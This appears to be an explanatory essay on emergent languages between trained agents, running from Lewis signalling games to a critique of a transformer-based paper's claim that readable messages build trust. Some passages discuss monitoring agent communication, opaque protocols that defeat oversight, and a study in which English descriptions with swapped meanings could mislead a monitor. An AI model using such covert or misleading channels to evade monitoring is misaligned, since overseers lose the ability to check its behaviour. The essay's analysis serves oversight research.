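# Can human-readable emergent languages support trust in unsupervised multi-agent AI systems?

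## How agents trained together come to invent a language

An emergent language is a system of messages that artificial agents develop during training because it helps them earn reward, with no meanings given in advance. An agent is a computer program, now usually a neural network, that takes in information and chooses an action based on it. If designers let one agent send symbols to another and reward both when they succeed at a joint task, the symbols tend to become informative. Some researchers argue that when people can read such a language, the system that uses it becomes transparent and so easier to trust. Judging that argument requires some idea of where the messages come from, and a game with two players and two signals shows most of how they arise.

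### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the game in his 1969 book *Convention*. He wanted to explain how language could be conventional when people without a language could hardly have met to agree on one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains, he treated a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, one that lasts because nobody gains by departing from it while everyone else conforms. In his example, the sexton of a church knows whether the redcoats are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea, and hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry to tell Paul Revere, who acts on what he sees. Any other pairing of lantern counts with troop movements would have worked as well, provided both men used it.

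The smallest version has two states of the world, 1 and 2, two signals, A and B, and two actions, also 1 and 2. A coin flip decides the state. The sender sees the state and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and picks an action. If the action matches the state, both players earn a reward of 1; otherwise both earn 0. Two codes win every round. A can stand for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse. Nothing in the game favours either code, but both players must use the same one. A sender on the first code paired with a receiver on the second loses every round, which is worse than the half they would win by guessing.

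In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) studied what happens when players cannot talk beforehand to agree on a code and learn by a very crude rule. The sender keeps an urn for each of two states, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver keeps an urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. In each round, the sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the state it sees, and the receiver draws one at random from the urn for the signal it receives. Both players then put their balls back, and if they won, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from.

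Suppose the first coin flip gives state 2, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws 2. They win, so the sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls marked 2 and one marked 1. The next time state 2 comes up, the chance of a win is 11/18, or about 61%, up from 1/2. The win also affects state 1, which has not come up yet. Because A now tends to produce action 2, a win in state 1 by way of A has probability 1/6, while a win by way of B has probability 1/4. The sender will therefore tend to learn to use B for state 1. Averaged over both states, the chance of a win has risen only from 50% to a little over 51%, but every further win of this kind makes the next one more likely.

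Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, this drift continues until the share of rounds won approaches 100%. From the even starting position, each of the two codes has probability 1/2 of becoming the one the players settle on. The game has other equilibria, in which the sender signals at random, the receiver guesses at random, and neither could do better by changing alone, but the urn players do not get stuck there. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes the change in terms of information. Each signal begins by carrying none and ends by carrying one bit, exactly enough to settle which of two equally likely states holds. Early luck, amplified by reward, determines what A means, so an observer cannot deduce it from the rules of the game and has to watch the play.

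The result is not a convention in Lewis's own sense, because he also required that everyone expect everyone else to conform and that all of this be common knowledge, and urns have no expectations. Lewis thought that people settle on whichever option stands out to them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later argued that in signalling games, chance can select an option even when none stands out.

With more states and signals, the same reward-based learning rule may not produce a separate signal for each state. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that play can settle permanently on a code with synonyms (several signals for one state) or bottlenecks (one signal for several states). With three states and three signals, for example, the players may use one signal for states 1 and 2 and the other two interchangeably for state 3. They then win every time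 in state 3 and half the time, on average, in the other two states, or two rounds in three overall.

### From urns to neural networks

A player's urns together form a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action for each thing the agent might observe. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial, with reward as the main teaching signal. In current work, a neural network computes the probabilities, and adjustable weights take the place of the balls. When an action earns reward, training shifts the weights to make that action more probable in similar circumstances. Each urn serves a single state, but a network's weights serve every input, so what the network learns from one photograph also changes how it responds to others. This difference matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to read the resulting language.

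The standard test is the referential game, where a sender (or speaker) sees a target and a receiver (or listener) must identify it from the sender's message. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built one from photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars, in 20 broader categories. In each round, both agents receive the same two photographs, which show different kinds of object. The sender is also told which is the target, and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver gets the symbol, sees the photographs in random order, and picks one. Both agents earn 1 if it is the target and 0 otherwise.

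After 50,000 training games the agents succeeded in 99% or 100% of test rounds, whatever the design of the sender, but their languages differed widely. A sender with a generic network used only two symbols, even when it had 100 available. A sender whose network compared the two images feature by feature used 38 or 58 of the 100, depending on how the experimenters represented the photographs. Lazaridou and colleagues then grouped the objects by the symbol most often used for each, and measured how closely the groups matched the 20 human categories. A perfect match would score 100%. The generic senders scored about 20% and the others between 32% and 46%. All of these scores were better than chance, and the two-symbol codes seemed to divide objects very roughly into living and non-living things.

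Two symbols are enough because the receiver has only two pictures to choose between. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that agents could in principle win this game just by comparing the brightness of patches in the two images. Training rewards a code that is good enough for the task, and Lazaridou and Baroni call it wishful thinking to hope that the code will also have other desirable features. A richer game can still produce a richer code. In a version described in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), the message is a string of symbols, such as "22 2 0", which might describe a car.

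All of these messages are discrete, meaning the sender must pick from a fixed set of symbols. Agents can also send continuous messages, which are vectors (lists of numbers that can take any value). The type of message affects how the agents learn. Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the error. A gradient can pass back through a continuous message, but passing it through a choice among symbols requires a special technique.

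Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two ways of training. In the first, called reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), no gradient passes between agents, and in its basic form each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of its environment. Useful messages are hard to find this way because reward arrives only when the sender's message and the receiver's interpretation happen to match. A sender may hit on a useful message, but if the receiver does not yet act on it correctly, no reward follows, and training pushes the sender away from that message.

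In the second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the output of one agent's network feeds directly into the other's during training. The message is a real number at this stage, and the receiver's error produces a gradient for it. The sender therefore learns how its message should have differed, whereas in RIAL it would learn only that the round went badly. Once training ends, the system converts each number to 1 if it is above zero and to 0 otherwise, so the agents communicate in discrete symbols. Surveys classify DIAL differently because its messages are continuous in training and discrete in use. Lazaridou and Baroni treat it as the leading example of continuous communication, while *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists it as discrete and contrasts it with CommNet, a system whose agents exchange continuous vectors.

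Discrete messages are easier for people to read than continuous ones because a reader can list the symbols and record when each one occurs. A continuous channel has no distinct symbols to list. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that it in effect joins the agents into a single large network, with the message as one more layer of internal activity. Reading the message is therefore much the same problem as reading the inside of any neural network.

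### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

People call such systems unsupervised in two different senses. In the first, the agents train without human labels for what their messages should mean. The photograph game fits this description, since the agents' only supervision was whether they communicated successfully. But human labels still influenced the agents' input, which was the output of a network already trained to classify photographs, rather than raw images. The 2018 paper on symbolic and pixel input notes that features of this kind already encode which objects are present.

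In the second sense, an unsupervised system is one that runs without a person watching it. A system can easily be unsupervised in one sense but not the other. A researcher may read every message between two agents that invented their own code, and a company may leave machines running overnight using signals that an engineer specified. Claims about trust often switch from the first sense to the second. They start from the fact that nobody taught the agents what to say, then recommend a readable language for systems that nobody oversees. A reading, meaning someone's account of what each message means, can provide the definitions that training didn't, but it doesn't ensure that anyone monitors the system.

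### From Lewis to deep learning

After Lewis's book and before the neural networks, researchers spent several decades running computer simulations, mostly to explain human language. The agents were simple and largely hand-built. In a 1998 study by the linguist John Batali, for example, one network turned the meaning of a phrase such as "you smile" into a string of characters, another network decoded it, and the strings came to mirror the grammar of the phrases. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) describes Luc Steels's "Talking Heads" experiment, in which two robots, left to interact freely, developed a language that bore little resemblance to any human one.

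Interest revived between 2016 and 2018, when researchers began using deep reinforcement learning. Agents could now work with realistic images and longer exchanges, and the aims shifted from explaining human language towards building useful machines. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, review 181 publications and say that one fundamental goal is communication that agents can use with people as well as with each other. They also find that the field has many measures but no easy way to compare results across studies. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, report that many papers study single features of human language, but none has tried to reproduce human language as a whole.

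Part of the original motive for this research is now outdated. In 2020, Lazaridou and Baroni described chatbots as extremely limited and hoped that agents that learned language by using it would do better. Language models trained on text have since become capable agents, and they start with English instead of symbols that have no meaning yet.

### Why people want to read the messages

One reason to decode an emergent code is to find faults. A score measures how often the agents succeed but gives little information about how they do it. In the three-state example above, winning two times in three might result from a noisy channel or occasional mistakes by either player, but inspecting the code would immediately show that states 1 and 2 share a signal. Lazaridou and Baroni give detecting such degenerate cases as one purpose of the large body of work on decoding emergent codes.

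Monitoring is more demanding because it has to happen while the system runs. If a person knew which symbol a warehouse robot sends when it finds an aisle blocked, they would learn of the blockage before the other robots changed course, and an odd use of the symbol might reveal a fault before it caused an accident. Working alongside the agents is more demanding still, because a person must also send messages and have the agents respond properly. Boldt and Mortensen count interaction with humans and explainable models among the field's main applications, and note that both depend on the emergent language resembling human language in the relevant ways.

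Some messages in an invented language can seem easy to interpret. Lazaridou and Baroni cite a 2017 system whose message for a pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where the first symbol marked food, the second baked food and the third pizza. Interpretation is usually harder. They compare it to linguistic fieldwork among aliens, where the researcher doesn't know where words begin and end, or whether a symbol keeps its meaning from one context to the next. In another game they describe, one agent held a fruit, the other held two tools, and they had to decide together which tool suited the fruit best. The agents swapped roles at random and learned to play well, but each used different codes for the same meanings depending on whether it was describing the fruit or the tools, so a dictionary compiled from an agent's messages in one role would have failed in the other.

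## The argument from readable messages to trust

Researchers who argue that readable messages justify trusting the agents usually do so in a sentence or two, in papers about something else. Bhardwaj (2025), in *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, presents a system in which one neural network describes what it observes to another in short strings of letters, and concludes that the system's transparency "builds trust in unsupervised systems". Bhardwaj criticizes earlier methods because their agents communicate in continuous vectors, which people can't interpret. This criticism fits CommNet better than RIAL, whose agents already chose from a fixed set of symbols. Bhardwaj does not define trust, and the experiments included no human users. "Unsupervised" here means only that nobody labelled the agents' messages.

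Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) had been more cautious in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. They wanted finer measures of communication than reward alone, and suggested that these might help people monitor agents, "whether for fault detection, assessing performance, or even building trust". They reasoned that people want to know why agents make certain decisions, and that understanding the agents' language would make this much easier.

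*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents an algorithm that groups messages by a property of the image they describe, such as a shape, and looks for symbols that stay the same throughout a group. The paper also calls interpretability critical to the usability of emergent communication systems and to trust in them. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, recommends discrete symbols and limits on message length to aid transparency. It also says that agents that work with people must make information "understandable and verifiable". Verifiable information is information that someone could check, even if no one has.

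Other researchers argue that unreadable messages can reduce trust. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, review research on emergent communication and conclude that its opacity "can undermine trust and hinder accountability". They imagine an electricity grid whose software agents develop their own compressed signals. When coordination fails, the operators can't work out why. Security software also has trouble detecting abnormal traffic, because the agents keep changing their protocol and normal traffic has no stable pattern. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that companies running inscrutable systems may be unable to meet basic compliance and oversight obligations.

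These worries are reasonable, though they come from scenarios rather than recorded accidents. They also don't establish Bhardwaj's conclusion, because opacity could ruin trust even if transparency were not enough to create it.

### What it means to trust a system

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) provides the most useful definitions for this argument. Under these definitions, a person trusts a system if the person believes it can keep to a particular contract and accepts vulnerability to what it does. A contract is any stated or implied commitment about the system's behaviour, and vulnerability means the person knows that something bad could happen. A loan officer who relies on an automated credit score, for instance, knows that a wrong score may lead to a default. Trust requires something to be at stake, so asking people whether they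 trust a program on a trivial task doesn't measure it.

Suppose two robots are searching a collapsed building, which their software divides into cells. Each robot can see the cell ahead of its partner but not the one ahead of itself, so each moves on the other's signal. The contract is that neither robot will send the other into a blocked cell. Their operator has no spare robots, so the search may end if one drives into rubble. The operator trusts the robots if he or she believes they will keep the contract and lets them go in on that basis.

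The contract may not cover everything the operator wants. Two robots that always signal each other to stay put would keep it perfectly but would never find anyone. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a system deserves trust without saying what people are trusting it to do.

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is the system's ability to keep the contract, and either can exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. They give the example of a user who trusts a program because it has a polished screen. A company with a large budget may well produce both a good screen and a good program. But the user's trust is unwarranted even if the program works, because the user would trust it just as much if someone secretly made its predictions worse.

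The same reasoning gives a way to test whether people's trust depends on how well a system works. Researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again. In the rescue case, they could replace one robot's software with a version that often misses obstacles and let the operator keep reading the messages. If the operator stays as confident as before because the list of symbols is still neat, the list is sustaining trust in the same way as the polished screen, regardless of how well the robot works.

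Jacovi and colleagues also argue that an explanation can warrant trust only if the user understands how the system really reaches its decisions and recognises that as a good way to reach them. An explanation, however simple, does not help someone who has no idea how the task should be done. The rescue robots' operator therefore needs to understand the signals correctly and know something about how robots should move through rubble.

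### Five premises

The papers that link readable messages to trust leave out most of the steps between them. For the rescue robots, the full argument needs five premises:

1. People can read the messages.
2. The reading is correct.
3. The messages affect what the agents do.
4. The reading holds in new cases.
5. If all of that is true, understanding the messages is enough to judge the system.

If people cannot read the robots' messages, the operator cannot use them to judge whether the robots are trustworthy, even if they are. Suppose the robots exchange lists of 200 numbers. A fixed pattern links each list to what the sender sees and what its partner then does, and the pattern would hold in any building. A correct account of this pattern would tell the operator everything relevant to the contract, but nobody can find one.

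An incorrect reading is worse in one respect, because it gives the operator false confidence. Suppose the robots use two symbols, K and L. The operator watches how each robot moves after receiving them, and records K as "the cell ahead of you is clear" and L as "the cell ahead of you is blocked". In fact K means "go forward", and the sender also uses it when the cell is blocked but a survivor lies just beyond. The receiver moves forward at every K in every building, so the operator's table predicts each of its moves. The table is wrong only about when the sender uses K, which is what the contract depends on.

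Even plain English can mislead in a similar way. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studies pairs of models in which one describes a language model's internal state in English and the other reconstructs the state from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. If the first model consistently swapped the meanings of its words and the second swapped them back, the score would be the same, but anyone who took the English at face value would be misinformed.

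Denamganaï also tested whether a language model acting as a monitor could pick out a true account of a conversation from close but false ones. A score of 0% matched the monitor's performance with shuffled evidence, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. With the English descriptions, the monitor scored 12% on one model and about 25% on another. With the original conversations, it scored between 92% and 100%. Swapped meanings did not explain the gap. The descriptions mostly conveyed which conversation was involved but lost the details that separated the true account from the false ones. These descriptions are commentary on a model, not messages between agents, but they show that readable text can still be a poor guide to the facts.

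The third premise is needed because a message that changes nothing can't explain what the agents do. Suppose K and L mean "clear" and "blocked" and the operator reads them correctly, but during training the receiver learned to ignore them and follow the beam of the sender's headlamp. When the beam swings across a blocked cell, the receiver drives into it, even though the sender's message is an accurate L. Messages can also be ignored when there is no lamp. Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages carried information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent.

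The operator also has to decide before each search whether to rely on the robots, and a reading that fits only past searches isn't enough for that. Suppose a table correctly interprets every message the robots have sent, but they have only searched dry buildings. They then enter a flooded one. The sender's network has never encountered water, and it responds to a deep pool with K. Its partner acts on the message as usual. The earlier messages would not have revealed the problem. Darius and colleagues warn that emergent protocols are highly specialised and vulnerable to even minor changes in the task, the environment or the team.

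The last premise fails if a system can break its contract through something its messages don't reveal. Suppose the operator writes a more careful table, in which K means "my camera shows nothing in the cell ahead of you". This translation is correct in every building, wet or dry, and the receiver always acts on the message. But the camera can't detect glass. If a sheet of glass blocks a doorway, the sender truthfully signals K and the receiver drives into the glass, even though the operator and both robots understood the message.

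The fault here began in one robot's camera and caused the other robot to have an accident. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) explains that local errors can spread between agents and become risks for the whole system, so people can't decide whether to trust the system by judging each agent separately. It also recommends making agents' interactions interpretable instead of relying only on tests of their outward behaviour. Readable messages would help with this, although the operator would still need to inspect the camera.

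### Some evidence, or enough?

If all five premises are true, the operator can judge whether the robots keep the contract, but may find that they don't and so not trust them. For example, if the table shows that the sender uses K for blocked cells, a sensible operator will keep the robots out of the building. Jacovi and colleagues count this as a success, since one purpose of explanation is to increase distrust in systems that don't deserve trust.

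*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports a similar result. Professional controllers examined software agents that issued clearances to aircraft, and a display showed them the aircraft relevant to each agent's reasoning. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of the standards of good controlling, and set their trust accordingly. These agents had not invented a language, but the same lesson applies to agents that do. Some systems are bad, so transparency that always increased trust would be suspicious.

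The claim that readable messages build trust can therefore be weak or strong. The weak version is that reading the messages gives people some evidence about whether the system keeps its contract, and the strong version is that it gives them enough to warrant trust without further checks.

Some invented figures show how much the weak and strong claims differ. Suppose the operator initially thinks the robots are equally likely to keep or break the contract, then reads a day's messages and finds nothing wrong. Suppose also that 95% of robot pairs that keep the contract would pass this inspection, but so would 60% of those that break it, because of headlamps, floods and glass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that these robots keep the contract is now 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. This is higher than 50%, so the weak claim is true, but few operators would send in their only robots with a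 probability that low. For the strong claim to be true, the 60% would have to be close to zero.

The operator's evidence here is the content of the messages. If good and bad pairs are equally likely to develop a readable code, learning that the code is readable leaves the probability that a pair is good at 50%.

Weak evidence can still be valuable. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss, but whose explanations show that it does better on some kinds of case than on others. Its users can then rely on it for those cases and ignore it elsewhere. Similarly, if the robots' messages showed that they confuse K and L only in thick smoke, the operator could pull them out whenever smoke appeared. In both examples, people can anticipate when the system will fail, even though the system itself has not improved.

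Most of the sources make the weak claim or one different from both. Lowe and colleagues say only that better measures of communication may help to build trust. Chen and colleagues say that structured messages promote transparency, but not that transparency is sufficient for trust. Vanderplaetse and colleagues consider interpretability critical, which makes it a requirement but not a guarantee. Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* that it is "crucial for establishing trust" to understand what agents communicate, why, and how it affects their joint decisions. They also call for formal tools to analyse and constrain the agents' behaviour, and for tests in realistic, high-stakes settings, which would be unnecessary if understanding the messages were enough. Trust may not require interpretability at all, since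 people can also come to trust a system by watching how it performs.

Bhardwaj's sentence is the exception. It contains no "may" or "help" and no condition besides transparency, so taken literally it is the strong claim. More charitably, it might be read as a prediction that people will feel more trust when they can see what the symbols stand for. That could well be true, but a polished interface can also make people feel more trust.

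## What the transformer experiment behind the claim shows

Bhardwaj's sentence about trust ends a short paper on a system called Differentiable Inter-Agent Transformers (DIAT). Bhardwaj tested DIAT on three small tasks: naming observations, naming coloured shapes, and guiding a rescuer around a grid. The results are mixed. The result that looks most like a language is a vocabulary for coloured shapes, but the rules of the game may explain part of its structure.

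### How DIAT learns

In DIAT, the sender and the receiver are separate transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. For each item in a sequence, a transformer computes how much weight to give the others, a process called attention. This suits messages, since the effect of a symbol may depend on the symbols before it. The sender gets an input that the receiver can't access and sends one symbol per turn. Both networks receive the same reward.

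Each network learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agents play a batch of rounds with their current policies. For each choice, the algorithm then estimates an advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the agent could normally expect from that position. Training makes choices with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

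The difficulty is knowing how far to go. A batch contains a lot of luck, and a large change based on one batch can ruin a policy that was working. PPO therefore compares the new policy with the one that played the batch. If r is the new probability of a choice divided by the old one, and A is the advantage, the algorithm maximizes the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" replaces any r outside the given range with the nearest end of the range, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose that a sender, shown a red T, sends the symbol e with probability 0.20, and the round goes better than expected. Raising the probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.24, after which there is nothing more to gain from that batch. If the round had gone badly, the gain would have stopped at 0.16. The agents then play a new batch and the limits move with the policy.

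Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robots, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With ε at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With no clipping or other restraint, it was −0.39, worse than random. Each robot learned alone, whereas in DIAT two networks learn at once, so each has a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. Small steps should help there too, because once a receiver has begun to interpret e correctly, the next update will not change what e means.

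However, PPO does not guarantee a good code. OpenAI's tutorial *Proximal Policy Optimization* explains that a policy usually becomes less random as it learns to exploit the rewards it has already found. It can then get trapped in a local optimum, where every small change makes the policy worse even though a much better one exists. The urn players with three states could get stuck on a shared signal in much the same way.

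### Naming observations and shapes

In the naming game, the receiver has to identify what the sender has observed. Bhardwaj ran it with 4 possible observations, then 10, then many. The agents managed the smaller sets but mostly failed with the largest. This is roughly what one would expect from learning by reward alone, because the early successes from which a code develops become rarer as the set grows. A receiver that guesses at random is right one time in 4 with 4 observations, but only one time in 10 with 10.

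The game with shapes and colours produced the vocabulary on which the claim of readability mainly rests. The sender has six symbols, a to f, and a word can have up to four of them. The published table covers twelve meanings, each a shape in red or blue. The word for the red diagonal cross is "e", for example, and the word for the red T is "ee". Bhardwaj reads the six symbols as three pairs, with one member of each pair for red and the other for blue:

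| Red | Blue |
|---|---|
| e | a |
| d | f |
| b | c |

On this reading, replacing "e" with "a" changes the colour but keeps the shape. Bhardwaj also reads the table's word for the cross as a compound, "line plus diagonal". If both readings are right, the agents have invented a language with a trace of grammar, since separate parts of a word would stand for separate features of an object.

Six symbols allow 1,554 strings of one to four symbols, and the table lists 16, or about 1% of them. Someone monitoring the agents would want to know how often strings outside the table appear, because the table doesn't help interpret them. The low coverage need not be a fault, since a sender may never use most of the possible strings. The table also has more strings than meanings, so at least one meaning must have more than one string.

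All twelve meanings are single shapes, so the experiment doesn't show what the sender would do with a picture of two. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) trained agents on pictures of one object and found that the agents did worse on pictures of two. They point out that a message like "red square" is enough to identify a red square on its own, but can't distinguish a red square with a blue circle from one with a green triangle.

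### What the stopping rule could explain

In the naming game, a round ends as soon as the receiver guesses correctly, so the length of a word depends partly on the receiver.

Suppose a broken sender sends "e" whichever of four objects it sees. The receiver ignores the sender and guesses the objects in a fixed order, one per turn, until it finds the right one. Every round ends in success, and an experimenter who records the symbols sent in each round will write "e" for the first object in that order, "ee" for the second, "eee" for the third and "eeee" for the fourth. This looks like a perfect vocabulary, with a different word for every object, although the sender has conveyed nothing.

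If the shapes game has the same rule, something similar may have happened with the red T. The sender may send e for both the red T and the red diagonal cross, and the receiver guesses the cross first. If the object is the cross, the round ends and the table shows "e". If it is the T, the sender repeats e, the receiver guesses the T, and the table shows "ee". The length of the word would then reflect the order of the receiver's guesses, not the shape. This is an inference from the published rule and table, not a result that Bhardwaj reports.

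Six symbols are enough to identify twelve objects if the receiver gets two guesses. Telling twelve equally likely objects apart takes log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, and one symbol out of six carries at most log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. A sender that picked one symbol for each pair of objects and only repeated it would fall exactly one bit short, and the receiver could make up that bit with a second guess.

The rule might even explain some of the extra words. PPO trains policies that choose partly at random, so a receiver given "e" might usually try the diagonal cross first but sometimes try the T. The T would then appear as "ee" in most rounds and as "e" in a few, and a reader would take the two for synonyms.

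Agents tend to leave out information their partners can get in other ways. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) describes a game in which the receiver already knows some of the digits the sender sees. The agents developed a richer code only when more digits were hidden from the receiver, including when messages could vary in length. In the shapes game, a wrong guess also gives the receiver information that doesn't come from the sender, so the sender has less reason to supply it.

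*Memory Is Communication* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent but weaker evidence. Pairs of language models played a signalling game using symbols with no assigned meaning, and the researchers looked for the shortest message length at which a pair succeeded in at least 85% of the last ten rounds. When targets repeated only by chance, that length averaged 2.67 symbols. When each target had a 95% chance of carrying over to the next round, it averaged 1.00, perhaps because the receiver could often reuse the previous answer. But each average came from only three runs, and messages did not get shorter when the targets followed a hidden cycle that the receiver could in principle have learned.

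Word length has also depended on the conditions of the game in other experiments. In *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game*, Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues (2017) gave the sender a photograph of a mammal and the receiver a set of written descriptions, and let the receiver decide when to stop the exchange, up to a limit of ten turns. They also measured how well a separate image classifier recognized each kind of mammal. Exchanges were shorter for the mammals that the classifier recognized better, with a correlation of −0.81, so a long exchange was a sign that the animal was hard to identify. It would be a mistake to infer from a long exchange that the animal had more parts, and a reader makes nearly the same inference on seeing that the T has a longer word than the diagonal cross.

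Even when the sender alone decides where a message ends, its length may be a poor guide to its content. In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) trained agents to communicate 1,000 inputs in messages of up to 30 symbols. Ordinary agents used 29.6 symbols on average, but when the researchers replaced symbols at random, one at a time, only about 3.3 per message affected the receiver's answer. When they penalized the sender for long messages and rewarded the receiver for working out the answer early, the average length fell to 5.5 symbols for the same inputs. The ordinary agents did almost the opposite of what Samiei and colleagues describe as a general tendency, which is for agents to send the shortest message that satisfies their training. Message length is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the training rewarded.

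Some of Bhardwaj's reading is unaffected by the stopping rule. Before the first guess, the rule gives the receiver no information, so any difference between the first symbols of two words must come from the sender. If words for red shapes begin with e, d or b and words for blue shapes begin with a, f or c, the sender is conveying colour. The pairing of particular red symbols with particular blue ones is less secure, because there are six ways to pair them and Bhardwaj could look at the finished table before choosing one.

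The cross is stronger evidence of compounding, because repeating one symbol can't produce a compound of "line" and "diagonal". But the second symbol may not mean "diagonal". If the receiver gets the symbol for a line and wrongly guesses the line, the next symbol only has to distinguish the cross from the few remaining objects, and any symbol the agents had settled on could do that. The compound reading would be more convincing if the same symbol also marked an added diagonal in other shapes, which is the kind of regularity that measures of compositional structure are designed to detect.

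### How to find out

A simple experiment would help decide between the two accounts of "ee". The experimenter shows the trained sender each of the twelve objects and has it finish its four-symbol string before the receiver acts. If the sender has a different word for each object, it will produce twelve distinct strings. If it sends "eeee" for both the red T and the red diagonal cross, the difference between "e" and "ee" in the published table came from the receiver.

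If the sender chooses its symbols partly at random, the experimenter would need to run many trials for each object and check whether two objects produce the same mixture of strings. If training rounds nearly always ended by the second turn, reward has hardly shaped the third and fourth symbols, and two strings that differ only there may differ by accident. It would therefore be sensible to count distinct strings over the first two symbols as well as over all four.

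Another natural test is to let the receiver guess once, after the complete string, and measure how often it is right. If both objects produce "eeee" and come up equally often, the receiver can't be right more than half the time on those two. A low score would be harder to interpret than a low count of strings, though, because the receiver would be playing under unfamiliar conditions. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026) reports that when simulated speakers began talking to "impatient" listeners, which try to interpret a message before it ends, accuracy dropped at first and then returned almost to its earlier level over several rounds of communication. A pair of DIAT agents might also lose accuracy when the timing changed, even if their words were good.

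Twelve distinct strings would confirm only the claim about the sender. Testing whether the receiver uses all the symbols requires changing the messages and observing what the receiver does.

### The rescue grid

The last task is the closest to the uses that people have in mind when they talk about trust. A survivor is somewhere on a 3×3 grid. An observer can see where and sends a string of three symbols, each one of three kinds, to a rescuer who has to find the survivor. In a harder version, the grid also contains an obstacle in a random position. Bhardwaj compared DIAT with a baseline and averaged the results over 500 rounds:

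| | Survivors saved | Average reward | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no obstacle | 34% | −10.69 | 3.38 |
| DIAT, no obstacle | 65% | 2.08 | 2.51 |
| Baseline, one obstacle | 32% | −10.26 | 3.36 |
| DIAT, one obstacle | 39% | −8.58 | 3.10 |

The improvement without an obstacle is large, and chance in the test rounds is very unlikely to explain it. The seven-point improvement with an obstacle is much less certain. If each figure comes from 500 independent rounds, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 13 points. The interval accounts only for chance in the test rounds, and another training run might produce a better or worse pair of agents.

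According to Bhardwaj, the code formed because chance links between strings and positions grew stronger as they earned reward, as in the urns. In the version without an obstacle, this process produced a code that distinguished only two regions of the grid.

The paper refers to 27 positions, but a 3×3 grid has nine, and 27 is the number of strings the observer can send. Telling nine equally likely cells apart takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. A code for two regions carries less than a third of that, at most 1 bit, and slightly less here because nine cells can't be divided equally. The observer had three times as many strings as it needed to name every cell, so the limit came from what the agents learned, not from the channel.

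One bit can still raise the score a lot. A rescuer without information must use the same search plan wherever the survivor is. Two distinguishable messages allow two plans, which can at most double the chance of success. If the baseline searches about as well as possible without messages, a two-region code can reach at most 68%, and DIAT reached 65%. In that case, the agents apparently made good use of a very small vocabulary. If the baseline searches less well than that, some of the gain may have come from better movement by the rescuer rather than from the messages.

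With an obstacle, the agents never settled on a stable code. Bhardwaj notes that there are 9 × 8 = 72 arrangements of survivor and obstacle and only 27 strings, so the observer can't have a separate string for each. But this doesn't explain the failure, since the observer could have ignored the obstacle and still named the survivor's cell exactly. Bhardwaj's other suggestion, that chance plays too large a part, is more plausible. If a string has begun to mean the top-right corner and the rescuer then hits an obstacle on the way there a couple of times, the lost reward can undo the association before it is established.

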